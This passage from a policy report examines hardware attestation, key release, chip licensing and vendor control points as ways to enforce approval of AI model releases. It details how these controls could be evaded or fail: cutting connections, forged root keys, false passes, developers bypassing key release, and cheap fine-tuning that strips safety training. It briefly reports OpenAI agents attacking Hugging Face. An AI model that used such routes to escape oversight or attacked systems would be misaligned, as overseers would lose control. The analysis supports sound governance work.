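| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 48,000 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 2,000 |
| 1 week | 1 week | 3.5 days | About 290 |
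| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | About 70 |

If the model gave 6,000 harmful answers a day, as in the earlier example of a test that was too short, a one-week permission could allow 42,000 more after the attestors withdrew their approval. A one-hour permission could allow about 250, but a 31-minute fault at the key service could then start shutting down a system that nobody objects to.

Other fields let secrets and keys stay in use for very different periods. When administrators replace the secret that one program uses to log in to another, Cloudflare lets them keep the old secret valid for between one hour and 30 days, or cancel it at once, according to *Grace periods for service token rotation* (2026). US government guidance recommends that high-impact federal systems use each access-token signing key for no more than 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token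 security guidance for federal cloud systems*. The guidance acknowledges that revoking a token may not take effect everywhere if services accept it without checking with a central server. A machine that unlocks a model with a stored key and never contacts the key service again poses the same problem.

The machine's permission to run the model and the attestors' approval should expire separately. Software can renew the permission automatically every few hours, but people have to decide whether to renew the approval. SC Media's *Setting an acceptance period and the conditions that end it early*, which is about companies that formally accept a known security risk, describes how such renewals go wrong. In its example, a company has renewed an acceptance every year for five years, although the manual check that justified it ended in the second year. The article recommends tying the acceptance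 period to whatever justifies the decision and letting the acceptance lapse if no review takes place by the review date. If a model were approved on condition that a filter works, the approval would last no longer than the interval between tests of that filter.

### When the key service fails

A machine that cannot reach the key service cannot detect the reason. The service may have crashed, or the cloud operator may be blocking the connection to keep out notice that approval has been withdrawn. The machine therefore responds the same way in both cases when its permission runs out.

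If a machine stops when its permission expires and it cannot reach the key service, nobody can keep a withdrawn model running by cutting the connection. But an attacker who takes the key service offline can shut down every machine that depends on it, perhaps including ones that a hospital is using. If the machine continues for a grace period, short outages do no harm, but withdrawing approval takes longer to work. With a one-day permission and a three-day grace period, a withdrawn model can run for up to four days.

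The parties can make failures rarer by running several services that can each release the key, but every extra copy of the key is another that someone could steal. Splitting the key avoids most of that problem. If a single service is down 1% of the time, machines cannot renew for about 88 hours a year. If the key is instead split among three servers so that any two shares are enough, and each server fails independently 1% of the time, renewal is impossible for less than three hours a year, and a thief still needs two shares.

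Another fallback is to let the machine load an older approved model under a separate permission. Users would still have a working service, though it might be worse. This only helps if the reason for withdrawing approval doesn't also apply to the older model. It also requires the attestors to keep testing a model that may never be needed.

For low-stakes uses, a long permission with a grace period seems reasonable. For a model with dangerous abilities, an interruption is usually the smaller harm, so the machine should stop. The attestors should choose the fallback when they approve the model, because during an outage there will be pressure to keep the service running. None of these arrangements protects against the cloud operator. NVIDIA points out that the operator can always delete the program or block its network, and that confidential computing does not prevent this.

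### Copies outside the key system

Key release restricts only people who lack the unencrypted weights. It suits a model owner who doesn't trust the company running the machines. As Siddique told Pogorelec, WCM "protects the model from the customer." In the running example, the authority also wants to restrain the developer, who trained the model and presumably still has the original weights. If the attestors refuse to approve the release, the developer can load those weights on another machine that doesn't need a key.

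To close this gap, the training software would have to run in a TEE and output only weights encrypted with a key the developer does not hold. Attested training on that scale is not yet practical. The developer could also delete its unencrypted copies, but nobody can prove that no copy remains. For now, key release can stop the cloud operator from running an unapproved model and a developer's employees from deploying one by mistake. If a whole company decides to ignore a refusal, stopping it is mostly up to the law and to users' software that will not connect to a machine without valid evidence.

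The remaining copies also need protection from thieves. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 security controls to protect weights from organised criminals and insiders, and estimates that organisations could introduce them within six to twelve months. Encrypting the copy sent to the cloud would cover only a small part of these controls.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, there is no key to withhold. Bengio and Hadfield-Menell describe open-weight models as ones that people can modify arbitrarily, use without oversight and spread irreversibly. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) cites Microsoft and NVIDIA as saying that organisations holding the weights can remove a model's safety behaviour and that a provider can no longer enforce its safeguards everywhere. An approval rule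 therefore has to treat publishing the weights as a separate decision from offering a service, because the attestors cannot reverse publication.

### Conditions built into the chip

If the chip itself required permission to work, approval could be enforced whether or not the weights were encrypted. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme called offline licensing. A licence is a signed digital file that lets one AI chip do a fixed amount of work. A meter on the chip counts the work, and when the licence runs out, the chip shuts down or slows down until its owner obtains another.

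The scheme has to prevent several kinds of cheating. The chip checks the licence provider's signature with a public key stored in memory that nobody can change, so owners cannot write their own licences. Each licence contains the identifier of one chip, so an owner cannot use it on another. Licences are also numbered in rising order, and the chip rejects any licence with a lower number than the last one it used.

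The meter could count calculations, energy or data moved to memory. O'Gara and colleagues cite Petrie's argument for counting clock cycles, the steady ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are fairly easy to track and hard to falsify. At 1.5 billion ticks a second, a licence for 30 days of continuous use would cover about $3.9 \times 10^{15}$ ticks. But a licence measured in ticks doesn't run out while the chip is switched off. An owner who expected to lose permission could save unused licences and keep using the chip after the provider stopped issuing them. A licence with an end date would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock that its owner could not alter.

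Small licences allow quicker withdrawal but need more frequent renewal, as with keys. More importantly, a licence, unlike a key, controls the amount of computing a chip does, whatever it is computing. A meter does not distinguish an approved model from a refused one, so an authority could stop all work on a chip but could not permit only the approved model unless the chip also attested what it was running.

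Proposals for *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, aim at rules of that kind. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) recommends these guarantees for open-weight models. It argues that restricting access to weights pushes people towards smuggled chips and unsupervised services, and that it would be better to distribute weights widely and put the safeguards in the hardware. For example, a chip might log training runs and limit the computing available to work that lacks attestation.

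Such a limit could hinder large undeclared deployments, but it is poorly suited to stopping one of the threats Gomes lists, further training that removes a model's safeguards. In an experiment by Qi and colleagues that Gomes cites, ten examples and less than $0.20 of computing compromised a model's safety training. A limit low enough to prevent that would stop most legitimate work too. Small models also run on ordinary computers, which the rules for data-centre chips would not cover.

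These mechanisms are at very different stages:

| Mechanism | What it controls | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Key release after attestation | One encrypted model | Vendors offer it for protecting weights |
| Weight Custody Manifest | One encrypted model, under jointly signed conditions | Developer preview; public demonstration without real hardware evidence |
| Chip licences | The amount of work one chip can do | Intel sells licences that unlock features of some processors; AI licensing exists only as designs |
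| FlexHEG | What kinds of work a chip will do, and how much | Proposal |

O'Gara and colleagues describe research on hardware licensing for AI as being at an early stage. Intel already sells licences, under the name Intel On Demand, for chip functions that stay locked until the customer pays. AI governance is a much harder setting, because a customer who broke Intel's lock would gain only some extra features, while the owner of an AI chip might gain a military or commercial advantage and would have the chip in its own building for years. The chip would have to resist tampering with its meter, its memory and the circuit that slows it down, even while its power is off.

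Chips already in use are also a problem, because their owners can keep running unapproved models on them until the hardware wears out or becomes too slow to matter.

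## How one company can come to control the outcome, and how that control can be divided

An approval rule names its attestors but usually not the companies whose keys and services every hardware report depends on. Several of these companies can stop a release. In the running example, the release would fail if NVIDIA's verification service rejected the GPU's report, even if the developer, the auditor and the public authority had all approved the model.

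As verifiers, these companies can accept a machine that is not running what its report lists (a *false pass*) or reject one that meets every condition (a *wrongful refusal*). If the rule requires a valid report before release, a single wrongful refusal blocks the release however the attestors vote. A false pass does less by itself because the attestors must still approve the model. Once they have, a false pass could let a machine obtain the decryption key and then run the model without its filter or copy the weights.

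### Who holds each point in the chain

Suppose the rented machine has an AMD processor and NVIDIA GPUs, and the cloud operator is independent of both companies.

| Control point | Usual holder | How it could cause a false pass | How it could refuse wrongly | What outsiders could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root keys | AMD and NVIDIA | Certify a key that belongs to no real chip | Decline to certify a genuine chip | The refusal, but rarely the false pass |
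| Firmware updates | AMD and NVIDIA | Sign firmware that reports false measurements | Stop updating a chip, so that it falls below the required version | The refusal, which looks like ordinary end of support |
| Revocation lists | AMD and NVIDIA | Leave a stolen key off the list | List a sound key, or give no answer | A wrong listing; silence looks like an outage |
| Reference values | NVIDIA for GPU firmware; the developer or auditor for serving software | Publish a value for unsafe software | Withdraw the value for sound software | Both, if someone keeps copies |
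| Verification service | NVIDIA, Intel, the cloud operator or an attestor | Pass evidence that should fail | Fail evidence that should pass | Both, if someone keeps the evidence and checks it again |
| Key release | The developer, a custodian or the attestors | Release the key without approval | Withhold the key | The refusal; the release only if there is a reliable log |
| Cloud | The operator | Exploit a hardware flaw or open the server | Delete the program or cut its connection | The refusal |

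The root keys are the hardest to check. Gloria Z explains that anyone who can certify a chip's key can produce valid reports of any measurements without having a chip. A verifier could find nothing wrong with such a report. The holder of a root key can also refuse to certify a chip, but this takes effect more slowly because verifiers can reuse saved certificates. AMD issues a certificate for each chip and firmware version, and a verifier that has saved a copy can keep using it until the firmware changes.

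Control of the firmware gives the manufacturer nearly as much power. An AMD report includes the firmware's version number but not its hash, so if AMD signed a second program under the same number, a verifier could not tell the two apart. The manufacturer also influences refusals through the timing of its updates. If an authority requires the latest patch, each release suspends every machine that has not yet installed it. Suspension may be the right response to a serious flaw, but the manufacturer decides when it starts.

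A verifier that checks carelessly for revoked certificates can give the cloud operator another way to control the outcome. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a service that reports in real time whether a GPU's certificate is still good. The sample query leaves out the nonce and skips the check on the answer's signature. This is harmless in a demonstration, but a verifier that copied it would accept an old or forged "good" answer from anyone who controlled its network connection, and so might miss a revocation.

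AMD has more power than NVIDIA to make a machine pass falsely. AMD's signature covers the serving software, so AMD could invent the whole software record and attach a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU elsewhere. NVIDIA alone could not make a machine with the wrong software look right. It could only misreport the state of the GPU, though that would still be enough to expose the weights. Either company can block the machine by itself, and if the machine had an attested network card from a third maker, that maker could block it too.

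NVIDIA controls most of the GPU's attestation chain. It holds the root key, signs the firmware, and runs the revocation service. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* separates the service that publishes signed reference values from the one that compares a GPU's evidence with them. This separation is sensible engineering, but it doesn't divide control because NVIDIA runs both services.

### Fleet Intelligence

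NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool collects data on the health and configuration of a customer's GPUs and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud. When NVIDIA announced the tool in December 2025, it called it "opt-in" and said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Less than a year later, on 30 November 2026, the company said that it would require non-US neoclouds, which are specialist companies that rent out GPUs, to use the tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA was then under heavy US government scrutiny over chips reaching China. NVIDIA says the tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs.

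The tool's integrity check depends on NVIDIA at every step. According to NVIDIA, its own verification service checks each GPU's signed report daily or on demand, and the customer sees a pass or fail on a dashboard. Customers can inspect the source code of the program that collects the data, and that program cannot change a machine's settings.

Attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For a Hopper GPU such as the H100, the tool has only unsigned readings, which an operator with full control of the server could presumably alter. A signed report covers the chip's authenticity and configuration but not its location. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that NVIDIA has not explained how it will check locations or said when the requirement starts. It adds that the number of GPUs covered does not indicate how well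 the tool would catch diverted ones.

Press accounts also differ on who does the checking. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that NVIDIA will verify identities and locations during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles as it tightens checks* reports that customers will verify them for the agency's audits. A provider that disputed a failed check would be much better off under the second arrangement, because it would have the evidence and could show it to others.

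NVIDIA has announced no penalties, as TechRadar notes, but an obvious one would be to stop selling to a customer. According to the Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive testified that its general counsel put a customer called Megaspeed on a no-sale list after NVIDIA could not carry out some inspections of shipments. Huang also said that NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China.

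A no-sale list affects future purchases but doesn't stop chips that have already been delivered, so the requirement doesn't currently give NVIDIA a way to switch off an approved model. It would if a key-release policy required a current pass from Fleet Intelligence, because a machine that failed the daily check would lose its permission at the next renewal. The same would be true if a law made the pass a condition of operating.

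Cloud providers that depend on NVIDIA's chips may find it hard to object. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a US company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin he was worried about delays for honest customers who had already passed background checks. But he said he would adopt the tool if it helped his customers get approval to buy GPUs.

### Phones that Google's service does not accept

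The best-known dispute about wrongful refusal concerns phones. Many banking apps use Google's Play Integrity service to check that a phone is a genuine Android device before they will run on it. GrapheneOS is a security-focused version of Android for Google's Pixel phones. The phone's hardware can sign an accurate report that it is running GrapheneOS, and the project publishes the key fingerprints that a verifier needs to recognise the system. Play Integrity still does not return the verdict that these apps usually require, because Google reserves it for systems it has certified.

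GrapheneOS's developers object that certification has little to do with security, since certified phones that have gone years without an update can pass. Google says certification shows app developers that a phone has passed Google's compatibility tests, and that each developer decides how to use the verdict. On recent versions of Android, Google's strictest verdict also requires a security update from the past year. This partly answers the objection, but only for apps that check for that verdict.

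In this dispute the hardware report was accurate, and the refusal came from the verification service's list of acceptable systems. An app developer can avoid the problem by reading the hardware report directly and keeping its own list. Few developers have much reason to do that extra work for a small group of users, so the default service's list determines most outcomes. An authority that receives only "pass" or "fail" from NVIDIA or a cloud company would depend on that company's decision in the same way. If it also receives the signed evidence, it can at least check a refusal.

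### The case for leaving control with the vendor

Manufacturers have good reason to keep the number of root keys small. Suppose each root has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. A verifier that accepts one root runs a 1% risk of trusting machines that don't exist. If it accepts any of five, the risk is 4.9%.

A system with many roots can fail through a breach at just one of them, as happened with website certificates in 2011. An intruder at DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate company, issued false certificates for Google's sites. Browsers accepted them because any company on a browser's list could vouch for any website.

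Someone also has to revoke broken devices. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do this because researchers tend to report flaws to it first, and it knows which chips share a design or a batch of keys. If a committee had to approve each revocation, a thief could keep using a stolen key until the members agreed.

The argument for a central verifier is weaker. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* calls the company's hosted service both the most secure and the simplest option. That is probably true for a customer that would otherwise forget to update its own verifier, or would run it on the machine being checked, but an auditor or a public authority should be able to run its own verifier properly.

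Vendors lose money whenever they refuse a paying customer, which helps protect customers against arbitrary refusals. This protection is weaker when a government wants the refusal, as the Fleet Intelligence requirement suggests.

These arguments justify having one well-guarded root for each maker's chips and letting the manufacturer announce a revocation immediately, but the manufacturer doesn't also have to decide whether a machine passes. The authority could treat a revocation as a strong warning and suspend new approvals at once, while the attestors still decide what happens to services already running.

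### Running the verifier independently

The cheapest way to divide control is for an attestor to run the verifier. How much this achieves depends on where the verifier gets its data:

| Arrangement | Who compares the evidence | Source of reference values and certificate status | What NVIDIA could still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's hosted verifier | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | Any GPU |
| Local verifier | The customer | NVIDIA, over the network | The data that the verifier needs |
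| Trust Outpost | Software on the customer's premises | Stored copies of NVIDIA's data | Access to the product, and new data |

NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a local verifier that lets the customer make the comparison, so NVIDIA can no longer misreport the result. Intel's verification service offers a similar option. Intel explains that its local program still takes the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA, so its main benefit is that customers don't need NVIDIA's hosted verifier to be available.

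Trust Outpost goes further by storing that data locally, which suits sites with no outside connection. According to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, access requires an agreement with NVIDIA, so a customer that wants protection against a refusal by NVIDIA still needs the company's agreement to get it.

Stored data can also go out of date. If an authority refreshed its copies weekly, it could keep approving known machines during a week-long interruption, but it might also accept a revoked GPU for up to a week. It could reduce this risk by updating certificate status frequently, because that can change at any time. It can keep the signed reference value for a particular firmware version, which does not change.

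An organisation can also run its own server and still leave the decision about GPU evidence to NVIDIA. For example, Trustee is open-source software for running one's own verifier and key-release service, but in the setup NVIDIA documents, it sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's hosted verifier. An authority should therefore ask which outside services a verifier contacts, and test whether it still works when they are unavailable.

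None of these arrangements protects against misuse of the root key. An independent verifier would accept a fictitious GPU with a properly signed certificate, just as NVIDIA's own verifier would.

### Several vendors, public logs and owners' endorsements

With a second chip maker, the parties have to decide whether they are more concerned about wrongful refusals or false passes. As with attestors, accepting a report from either an AMD or an Intel machine makes a wrongful refusal less likely and a false pass more likely, and requiring reports from both does the opposite. Accepting either may be reasonable for a commercial chatbot, because a dispute with one supplier is more likely than that supplier secretly forging evidence. An authority worried about a dangerous model would have more reason to require both.

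Replacing the GPU is harder than replacing the processor. Serving software written for NVIDIA's chips needs work before it runs well on another maker's. The model may then give slightly different answers, so the auditor would have to repeat tests. A second supplier protects against one supplier's refusal only if the developer has done this work beforehand. Otherwise the fallback would not be ready for weeks or months.

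Public logs can expose false passes that would otherwise leave no trace. After the DigiNotar attack, Google developed Certificate Transparency, in which certificate companies record the certificates they issue in public logs. Website owners can check these logs for certificates they did not request. Chip makers could log device certificates in the same way. An extra certificate for a known chip would be visible in the log, but a certificate for a chip that never existed would be noticed only if someone compared the log with production and sales records.

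Outsiders can already monitor NVIDIA's reference values to some extent. A page on the IETF's wiki describes a public NVIDIA service that lists the identifiers of all its reference files and lets users download the files. An auditor could save the list and files every day and notice when something disappears or changes. The saved copies would also help settle disputes about what NVIDIA had published on a given date. A customer would have to compare its file with the auditor's copy to rule out having received a special version.

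Machines can log their own reports too. *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, Trzupek's slides from the certificate company DigiCert, shows a deployment that sends its hardware report to a public log before it receives the model key. If the key-release service requires proof of that entry, anyone can later check the log for releases that should not have happened. The log's operator can then block a release by rejecting an entry, so the service should accept proof from more than one log. Logging also reveals when and how often a company starts new machines, which the company might consider a trade secret.

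Owner-issued endorsements, which tie a chip to a known holder, protect less against the manufacturer than against a thief, because a manufacturer that misused its root key could copy an endorsed chip's identifier into a false certificate. They would protect against the manufacturer only if the owner vouched for a key that the manufacturer could not reproduce. The owner can also refuse to endorse a chip.

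### Open hardware designs

Some open designs make such a key possible. Caliptra, started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is a small security block that companies can build into larger chips. After delivery, the machine's owner can add random data to the block, which derives a second identity key from that data and the factory secret. Someone with a copy of the factory secret could not calculate this key without the owner's data. Caliptra can also require both the owner and the manufacturer to sign its firmware, so the manufacturer could not install a special version unnoticed.

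In the running example, the cloud operator would be the owner. It would certify the second key, and the verifier would require certificates from both the operator and the chip maker, so neither company alone could make the verifier accept a machine that doesn't exist. Either company could still refuse to issue its certificate, but the attestors would know which one had refused.

OpenTitan, a project that Google helped found, is developing an open design for complete security chips. Gloria Z says both projects have made her more optimistic about open hardware, and notes that some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Publishing a design lets independent engineers look for mistakes and hidden functions, as they do with open-source software.

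Publishing a chip's design doesn't show that the factory built that design. Gloria Z describes fabrication and the supply chain as still quite opaque, and notes that an inspector with access to the factory becomes one more person whom everyone else has to trust. An open security block also covers only part of a processor. The memory-bus attacks described earlier exploited the way the main processor encrypts memory, so an open design for the block that signs reports would not have prevented them.

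Some designs would avoid factory-set secrets. A *physically unclonable function* derives a key from random physical differences between chips, so the manufacturer has no secret to insert or copy. Gloria Z sees this as a possible exception to the need to trust whoever supplies the keys. Someone would still have to certify that a public key came from a genuine chip and not from a program on a laptop, and that certifier could still approve false machines. The method would mainly protect the keys of real chips from theft at the factory.

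All of this needs new chips. A public authority that has to decide on a release next month can ask whether the cloud provider's next machines will support owners' keys, but it can't add that support to the H100s already installed.

### Appeals and fallbacks

An operator who is refused approval needs to know what failed, because "certificate revoked" calls for a different response from "no reference value found" or "service did not answer". The approval rule could require the verifier to return the reason and the signed data it is based on, and let the operator take both to a second verifier. If the two verifiers reach different results, engineers can look for the error.

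The rule also has to specify whether a machine can keep running while the attestors review an appeal. They might allow a known machine to continue for seven days if a vendor's service is unreachable and the machine's stored reference values still match. They should refuse this exception if there is credible evidence that someone has stolen the chip's key, because a thief could otherwise use the appeal to gain another week.

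Abrupt refusals can themselves cause harm. Trzupek's main example is an MRI scanner that runs a diagnostic model. He proposes checking the system when it starts, when it requests a key, and between procedures, so that it doesn't shut down with a patient inside. If a check fails, the scanner would switch to a reduced mode that doctors consider safe.

His slides also show how easily control can become concentrated again. The first arrangement divides control reasonably: the device maker and the AI developer supply reference values, DigiCert verifies the evidence, and a separate key broker enforces the result on which the regulator relies. In a later slide presenting DigiCert's product, the company also signs the model's identity and manages the TEE. Tampering there automatically revokes the keys, and an operator can suspend any workload from a dashboard. A hospital that bought the whole product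 would have the advantage of a single company to call when something broke, but that company could also take the hospital's model offline.

### Evidence that does not depend on the chip maker

Evidence from outside the chip can support an appeal and may reveal a false pass. An inspector can attach a power meter to a data centre without asking NVIDIA for a certificate. Gloria Z suggests comparing power use and network traffic with the operator's declared work, because training and answering users' questions leave different patterns. This would be most useful for detecting a large training run on machines that supposedly only serve users. It would be little help in detecting a missing output filter, which might use very little power.

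Recomputation is a more specific check. The operator publishes hashes of the model, its inputs and its outputs as jobs run. The auditor later picks some of these jobs at random and repeats them on another machine, using a TEE if the data must stay private. Any result that doesn't match needs an explanation. The parties have to record the model's random choices and agree on how much difference between chips to allow. If the second machine comes from another manufacturer, a false report from the first is much harder to sustain.

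A third method tests whether a model is in a GPU's memory. The auditor sends a random number and demands a quick calculation that uses both the number and the weights. A B200 can read its own memory at about 8,000 gigabytes a second, so reading 183 gigabytes takes roughly 0.02 seconds. Fetching the same data over a connection of 400 gigabits a second would take about 3.7 seconds. An answer that arrives in a tenth of a second therefore came from a machine that already held the weights. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the weights to check the answer. Even then, the test shows only that the model was in memory, and users might be talking to a different one.

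These methods require inspectors, site access and time to investigate false alarms. Gloria Z is also unsure how much detail power and network readings can provide. For an ordinary release, the methods are probably worth using only when someone has challenged the hardware evidence.

### TRACE and the limits of a common format

Switching verifiers or chip makers is easier if their records have the same format. TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is an attempt at a common format for AI agents and other confidential workloads. OPAQUE, the company behind the Weight Custody Manifest, contributed TRACE to the Linux Foundation in August 2026. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE, a hardware-backed runtime evidence specification* lists AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute as the other developers, but not NVIDIA.

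A TRACE record links the hardware environment to the software that ran, the policies in force, the types of data and the tools an agent used. According to Infosecurity Magazine, TRACE combines existing standards. RFC 9334 defines the roles, another standard defines the format for claims, and a third covers entry in a public log. An auditor could therefore use the same software to read records from several clouds.

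OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says that under the Linux Foundation "no single company gets to define what counts as proof." This fairly describes the format, since a neutral body will decide which fields a TRACE record contains, but the evidence in those fields still comes from existing hardware. TRACE was presented as a combination of established standards with no new root key, so a record from an AMD machine is only as trustworthy as AMD's keys. If AMD revoked the machine's certificate, the record would fail verification in every cloud that checked it. If someone forged AMD's signature, multiple clouds could accept the false record.

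The format could still weaken a vendor's hold in practice. A company that can move its records to another verifier is in a better position if a vendor refuses it unreasonably, and outside researchers can compare records more easily if they share a format. It is not yet clear how neutral the governance will be. Help Net Security reported that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, would host the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine reported the same but withdrew the statement after learning that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mention of the group from their announcements. TRACE's reference library had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so that figure is poor evidence of how many organisations use the library.

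### Approval between states

Intel, AMD, NVIDIA, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have their headquarters in the United States. Using products from several of them protects a foreign authority against one company's mistakes, but not against a US government demand to all of them. Gloria Z judges that relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable in an international treaty.

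The threat depends on the kind of approval. Suppose Malaysia's government wanted to approve a commercial chatbot that runs on NVIDIA chips. The US would have little reason to forge a report about that chatbot, but a refusal is plausible. Martin reports that under rules from November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. Fleet Intelligence adds a requirement that NVIDIA imposes only on non-US providers. Malaysia could prepare by keeping its own verifier and copies of the reference values, and by testing the model on a second type of hardware. These steps would keep existing machines in service for some time but would not supply new ones.

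In a treaty to limit dangerous AI, each state would also have to worry about false passes, and the same chip can provide good evidence to one side and almost none to the other:

| Machine's location | Chip maker's home | Main worry for the state doing the checking | Main worry for the state under inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | State A | A's government could have the maker certify false reports | Leaks of its models and data |
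| State A | State B, which is doing the checking | A could open the machines and extract their keys | B could invent violations, spy on the machines or refuse to certify them |
| State A | A third country | A could attack the machines or put pressure on the maker | The third country could do the same for B |

In the first row, State B has no good reason to rely on the report, since the operator and the chip maker answer to the same government. If State A buys its chips from B instead, that problem is solved, but B gains power over A's machines. Buying from a third country is better only if neither state has much influence there, and few countries can make advanced AI chips.

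Inspectors from the two states could together take apart a random sample of chips from a shipment and allow the rest into use. If someone had altered 5% of the chips, opening 60 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If only ten chips in 10,000 were altered, the chance would be about 6%. Inspectors would also miss a stolen key, because copying a key at the factory leaves no mark on the chip.

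Both states would therefore have to help create the keys. Each could contribute random data when a chip generates its key, and certify the resulting public key with its own root. Verifiers on both sides would accept a report only if it had both certificates, so neither state could invent a machine without the other. The chips would still need seals and guards against physical attack. Either state could also block every machine by withdrawing its certificates, so the treaty would have to provide for that, perhaps by letting the other side send inspectors within a fixed number of days. Negotiators may well prefer this risk to the risk of forgery, because a state would notice withdrawn certificates at once but might never discover a forged report.

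## What present laws and company procedures ask for

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, Illinois, California or New York makes hardware attestation a condition of releasing a model or counts it towards an approval. The release procedures of OpenAI and Anthropic don't either. Most of these rules don't require an outsider's approval. Under them, the developer in the running example would itself decide whether to release the model, the auditor would report on how the developer had behaved, and the public authority would mostly act once the model was in use.

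Attested results could still serve as supporting evidence without any new legislation:

| Rule | Evidence it relies on | Who judges | Where an attested result could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer's documents and evaluations | The developer, then the European Commission | The report on the model; the Commission's own tests |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published summaries and a yearly audit | The developer, then a private auditor and the state | The summaries; the audit file |
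| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Assessments by outside bodies | Verifiers certified by the state | The verifiers' methods |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer's own framework and reports | The developer, then the state | The published reports |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside audit | The company and its auditor | The audit file |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's procedures | Mostly internal test and risk reports | Company leadership | Test reports; the work of embedded evaluators |

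### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act gives extra duties to developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, such as assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. These developers don't need a permit to release a model, but the Commission can demand documents, run its own tests, and tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, with fines for refusal.

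A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk by the time of release, and normally have to use independent evaluators. Of all these rules, the code comes closest to requiring attestation, because its measures for protecting unreleased weights include attested TEEs, where appropriate, to guard the weights while they are in use.

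That measure is meant to prevent theft, so a developer could satisfy it without attesting any tests. But a developer that had set up attested machines to meet it would already have much of what an attested test needs, and could include the signed result in its report to the AI Office. The Commission could also run its own tests in a TEE, so it would not have to guard a copy of the weights.

For now, authorities mostly rely on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the EU, the UK and the United States (under an executive order it has since revoked) had set up an independent technical check on the training compute that developers report. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only when developers agree.

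### Illinois and the yearly audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers of such models with over $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, and it is the first state law to mandate such audits.

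Once a year, the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements, which include following a safety framework that the developer wrote. The auditor does not approve models, and a developer could release and retire one between two audits. The developer must explain in the framework how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy, which implies that the developer makes that decision.

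From 2027, the Act does impose one precondition on large developers, who may not deploy a model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company affected. Breaking the rules on publication, reporting or the framework can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

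An attested result would fit best in the transparency report that a developer must publish by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A large developer must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The summaries must be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims." A developer could include the signed statement from an attested test, but the Act does not require this, so a developer can also comply by publishing a score that nobody else can check.

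Other provisions would make attested testing easier to use:

- Giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it does not count as deploying it. A developer could therefore load its model into a TEE for the auditor's tests without first having to publish a transparency report.
- The auditor is entitled to the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. An attested test would protect the weights and still let the auditor keep a result that others can check.
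- The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. If the report relies on attestation, the developer should store the chip's certificates and the reference values with it, because the vendor may no longer publish them by then.

Attestation would help less in deciding whether a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. The Act lets each large developer explain in its framework how it decides this. A new digest proves only that the weights have changed, since even a trivial change produces one.

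Under the Act, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a broken TEE leaked the weights during testing and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground.

### California, New York and the White House accord

California has focused on who may verify AI systems. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that SB 813 requires a state agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) records that the governor approved the bill on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive describes a companion law, AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

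An approval rule could draw its fixed panel of auditors from such a list. The agency could also add attestation to certification without a new law, by deciding that a competent verifier should be able to check a machine's report for itself.

Certifying verifiers will require decisions about how they are funded. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-hosting company Hugging Face. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied for free, and a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. METR therefore depended on the company it was investigating for both its budget and its tools, although this doesn't show that its findings were wrong.

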